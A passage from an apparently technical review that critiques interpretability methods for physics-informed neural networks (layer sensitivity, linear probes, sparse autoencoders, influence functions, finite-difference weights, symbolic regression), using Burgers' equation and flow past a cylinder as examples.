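For the full training period, all seven matches were in the last two layers. In the other windows, several were in the first two, even between times 0.5 and 0.8, where the residual was about half as large as for the full period. Patkhedkar and colleagues conclude that a low residual and a low error may not be enough to detect changes in how the network works internally.

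The viscosity had the most consistent match, with one layer matching it best in 69 of 100 trials, but the response usually had the wrong sign. This may be because the trials only increase the weights. In the single-neuron network, a 10% increase in w makes the front steeper, as if the viscosity had fallen by 9%. Larger weights may also sharpen the front in the full network, whichever layer they are in.

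### How much the matches show

Apart from the viscosity, no quantity had a match with more than 35 wins in any window. If all seven layers were equally sensitive, the layer with the most wins would still average about 19 out of 100 trials by chance. The match for u_x moved from the last layer, with 23 wins, to the second, with 22, which could easily be chance. The viscosity's match moved to a different layer at times 1 to 2, with 73 wins, which is too large a change to be explained by chance. The count of seven is also inflated, because ν·u_xx is u_xx times a constant, so the two always have the same match.

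The averaging method may be a more serious problem. Patkhedkar and colleagues define a related score using the plain average of each quantity over the window. If the trials use the same average, they largely miss the front, because the average of u_x over the interval depends only on the values of u at the two ends, and the average of u_xx depends only on the slopes there.

Even with a better average, a large response would not show that a layer encodes a quantity. In the network v·tanh(wx), increasing v by 10% raises u_x and u_xx by 10% and u·u_x by 21%. Changing w also affects all three. Neither weight contains u_xx, which the software calculates from the network's formula in a separate step.

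The weights were also the same in every window, and only the times at which the researchers measured the response changed. One layer may matter most while the front is forming and another once it has formed, so the most important layer can differ between windows without the mechanism differing. The researchers trained only one network for Burgers' equation, so the 100 trials don't show whether training from another random start would give the same matches.

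The study therefore supports the narrow conclusion that a low residual doesn't guarantee that the same layer has the most effect on a quantity at all times. It doesn't show that the network lacks a consistent mechanism, or that unstable matches predict errors. When the window widened from 0.5–0.8 to 0.5–1.5, the residual rose nearly 300-fold while the number of stable matches stayed at two, so the residual was the better warning that the network had left its training period.

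A second experiment, on a damped spring, has similar weaknesses. After the training period, the network's output stayed at −1.19 while the true oscillation died away. Patkhedkar and colleagues report that the matches for mass and damping then became concentrated in a single layer. But by their own counts, mass and damping already shared a layer during the training period.

### Reading the terms from the last hidden layer

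*PhysSAE* provides stronger evidence that PINNs carry information about the terms of their equations. It trained 36 PINNs on 12 equations, including Burgers' equation with the same viscosity. It recorded the outputs of the 128 neurons in the last hidden layer at 20,000 points and used 80% of the points to fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of these outputs that approximates a term such as ν·u_xx. It then tested the probe on the remaining points. The true values of the term came from an independent solution. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the probe does no better than a constant.

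A high score alone is weak evidence, because 128 smooth functions can be combined to fit many shapes. The researchers ran the same test on untrained networks and on PINNs trained on other equations. For the Burgers PINN, the probe scored 0.66 for the diffusion term and 0.45 for the advection term, while 95% of the comparison networks scored below 0.08. In the third of the five layers, the scores were 0.03 and 0.06, so the terms become readable late in the network.

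They then wrote down five predictions and the scoring rules before training PINNs on three new equations, and all five predictions held. The table shows the probe scores and a check of whether each term could be calculated from the network's output alone. The check is necessary because this is sometimes possible, as with the standing front, where the diffusion term equals −u(1 − u²)/(2ν).

| Equation | Term | Trained PINN | 95% of comparison networks below | Cubic formula in x, t and the output |
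|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, bell-shaped start | u·u_x | 0.993 | 0.558 | 0.84 |
| Burgers, bell-shaped start | ν·u_xx | 0.991 | 0.149 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers | u²·u_x | 0.996 | 0.819 | 0.81 |
| Modified Burgers | ν·u_xx | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.58 |
| Advection–diffusion | a·u_x | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.96 |
| Advection–diffusion | D·u_xx | 0.998 | 0.224 | 0.70 |

The output explains much of the result for the advection terms but far less of it for the diffusion terms. The comparison is rough because the cubic formula has 20 adjustable parameters and the probe has 128.

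PINNs that failed to solve their equation lost some of this structure. For a Burgers problem with a lower viscosity, where the solution error was 30%, the probe for the size of the slope scored 0.54, below the comparison value of 0.82. A drawback of using probing to test a new PINN is that it requires a reference solution, which the user could instead use to measure the error directly.

A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether the network does, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activity into many simpler patterns. They removed the pattern that best matched a physical quantity and recalculated the output. Almost half of the change in the output fell in the 20% of the domain where that quantity was largest, compared with about a quarter or less for similar patterns that didn't match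 it. The effect on the residual was inconsistent. For the heat equation, removing the matching pattern from the fourth layer raised the residual much more than removing a control pattern did, but for Burgers' equation it made little difference.

None of the networks used for comparison had learned the same solution, so the results don't show that the high scores come from having the equation in the loss. A network trained only on values of that solution might score just as well. *PhysSAE* cites a 2025 study by Tucny and colleagues that looked directly at the weights of a PINN and found no obvious trace of the physics.

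### Tracing a prediction to its training points

Influence functions explain a prediction through the training points that shaped it. They estimate how much the prediction would change if the user left out one point and trained the network again. The formula is

influence = ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L,

where ∇L shows how the point's loss changes with each weight, H is the curvature of the total loss, and ∇f shows how the prediction changes with each weight. For a network trained on N points, dividing by N gives the estimated change. Suppose the "network" is just the average of ten temperature readings, and one reading is 1 °C above that average. The method estimates that leaving it out would lower the average by 0.10 °C. The exact answer is 0.11 °C.

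Naujoks, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *PINNfluence*, applied this to PINNs for steady flow past a cylinder. They compared an accurate network with two faulty ones, one trained with too few points and the other with an equation missing part of the advection term. They expected points near the cylinder to have a large influence, because the cylinder obstructs the flow. They also scored whether influence follows the direction of the flow.

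| Network | Influence from near the cylinder: velocity along the stream | Influence from near the cylinder: pressure | Direction score: velocity along the stream | Direction score: pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation, 10,000 points | 23% | 28% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Correct equation, 2,000 points | 18% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Incomplete equation, 10,000 points | 13% | 22% | 0.71 | 0.79 |

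The share from near the cylinder separates the accurate network from both faulty ones, so it could help find model error, which the residual misses. But there was only one network of each kind, and a user with a new flow wouldn't know what share to expect. The direction score is less helpful, because the network with too few points scored as well as the accurate one or better. Naujoks and colleagues interpret a high score as dependence on points upstream, but their published formula also counts points downstream of the prediction. They caution that passing such a test doesn't show that a network is correct.

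An expanded 2026 version, also called *PINNfluence*, covers several equations. It reports that poorly trained PINNs rely mostly on the initial conditions, whereas well-trained ones rely on the whole problem. This fits the failures on the convection equation, where the correct values never spread far from time zero. The same group's *Leveraging Influence Functions for Resampling Data in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Naujoks, Krasowski and colleagues, 2025) uses influence to choose better training points.

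*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found these estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) agreed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the estimates often differ from the result of retraining, but found that they can still identify influential examples. Most PINNs are small enough for a user to check a surprising result by removing a group of points and retraining.

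### Weights that form a numerical scheme

Instead of interpreting a PINN after training, researchers can choose a network whose weights already have a known meaning. *An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics* does this with only three weights. The network takes the values of u on a grid and outputs the values one time step later. A standard finite-difference scheme for the heat equation, u_t = μ·u_xx, does the same with the formula

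new uᵢ = uᵢ + C·(uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁), where C = μΔt/Δx².

Subtracting uᵢ and dividing by C should therefore leave the network with weights of 1, −2 and 1. Training it on the output of this scheme gave 1.00003, −1.99997 and 1.00003. The network also worked for a fluid next to an oscillating wall, a case that was not in its training data.

Readable weights can reveal mistakes that researchers would miss if they checked only the fit. In one test, the researchers trained the network on the exact solution for a single decaying sine wave. Four runs fitted the data but produced four different sets of weights, including (0.14, −0.38, 0.15) and (−0.04, −0.03, −0.04). The researchers attribute the differences to the zero boundary values and the random starting weights.

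A single wave can't determine the outer weights a and the middle weight b separately, just as a single decay rate couldn't separate conduction from leakage in the metal bar. The wave's height changes at each step in proportion to 2a·cos(kΔx) + b, where k is its wavenumber. Here cos(kΔx) is 0.946, and fitting the data requires a total of about −0.11. The correct weights give −0.108, and both wrong sets give −0.106. Training on six different flows together gave weights of 0.995, −1.986 and 0.992.

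The researchers also used a simulation of about 620,000 molecules, which contains no equation for the fluid as a whole. The weights were 0.984, −1.96 and 0.976, which imply a viscosity of 2.10, against an established value of 2.14. Some training runs gave unstable weights, such as 1.085, −1.860 and 1.077. These add up to 0.30 instead of zero, so a user can tell from the weights alone that even a uniform flow would grow at every step.

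For Burgers' equation with an added force, the network had three weights for diffusion and three for advection. The diffusion weights were 0.953, −1.907 and 0.954, equivalent to a viscosity 4.6% too low. The advection weights were −0.954, 0.932 and 0.022, compared with −1, 1 and 0 in the scheme that produced the data. Anyone can check how this network represents the terms of Burgers' equation, but only because its designers gave each term its own weights.

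The tradeoff is a much narrower scope. The network works on a fixed grid with a fixed time step, and the researchers tested it only in one dimension. More dimensions would require more weights and probably extra constraints to keep them physically meaningful. Three weights also can't reproduce an exact solution perfectly. For a flow with a sudden start, training on the exact solution gave weights about 10% too large, which made the predictions more accurate at first but less accurate later.

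### Formulas in place of weights

Symbolic methods are meant to produce a formula that people can read. In sparse regression methods such as SINDy, the user lists possible terms, such as u·u_x, u_xx and u³, and the program searches for a small set that describes how u changes over time. The resulting equation describes the data, so it doesn't explain how a PINN computes its solution. Sparse regression can't find a term missing from the list, and according to *An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics*, it often performs poorly on noisy or high-dimensional data.

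Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace fixed activation functions such as tanh with adjustable curves. *PhysSAE* mentions PINNs of this kind as a way to make networks readable as formulas. If a learned curve closely resembles a sine or an exponential, for example, the user can replace it with that formula. The replacement changes the output slightly, so the user has to recompute the residual with the formula in place.
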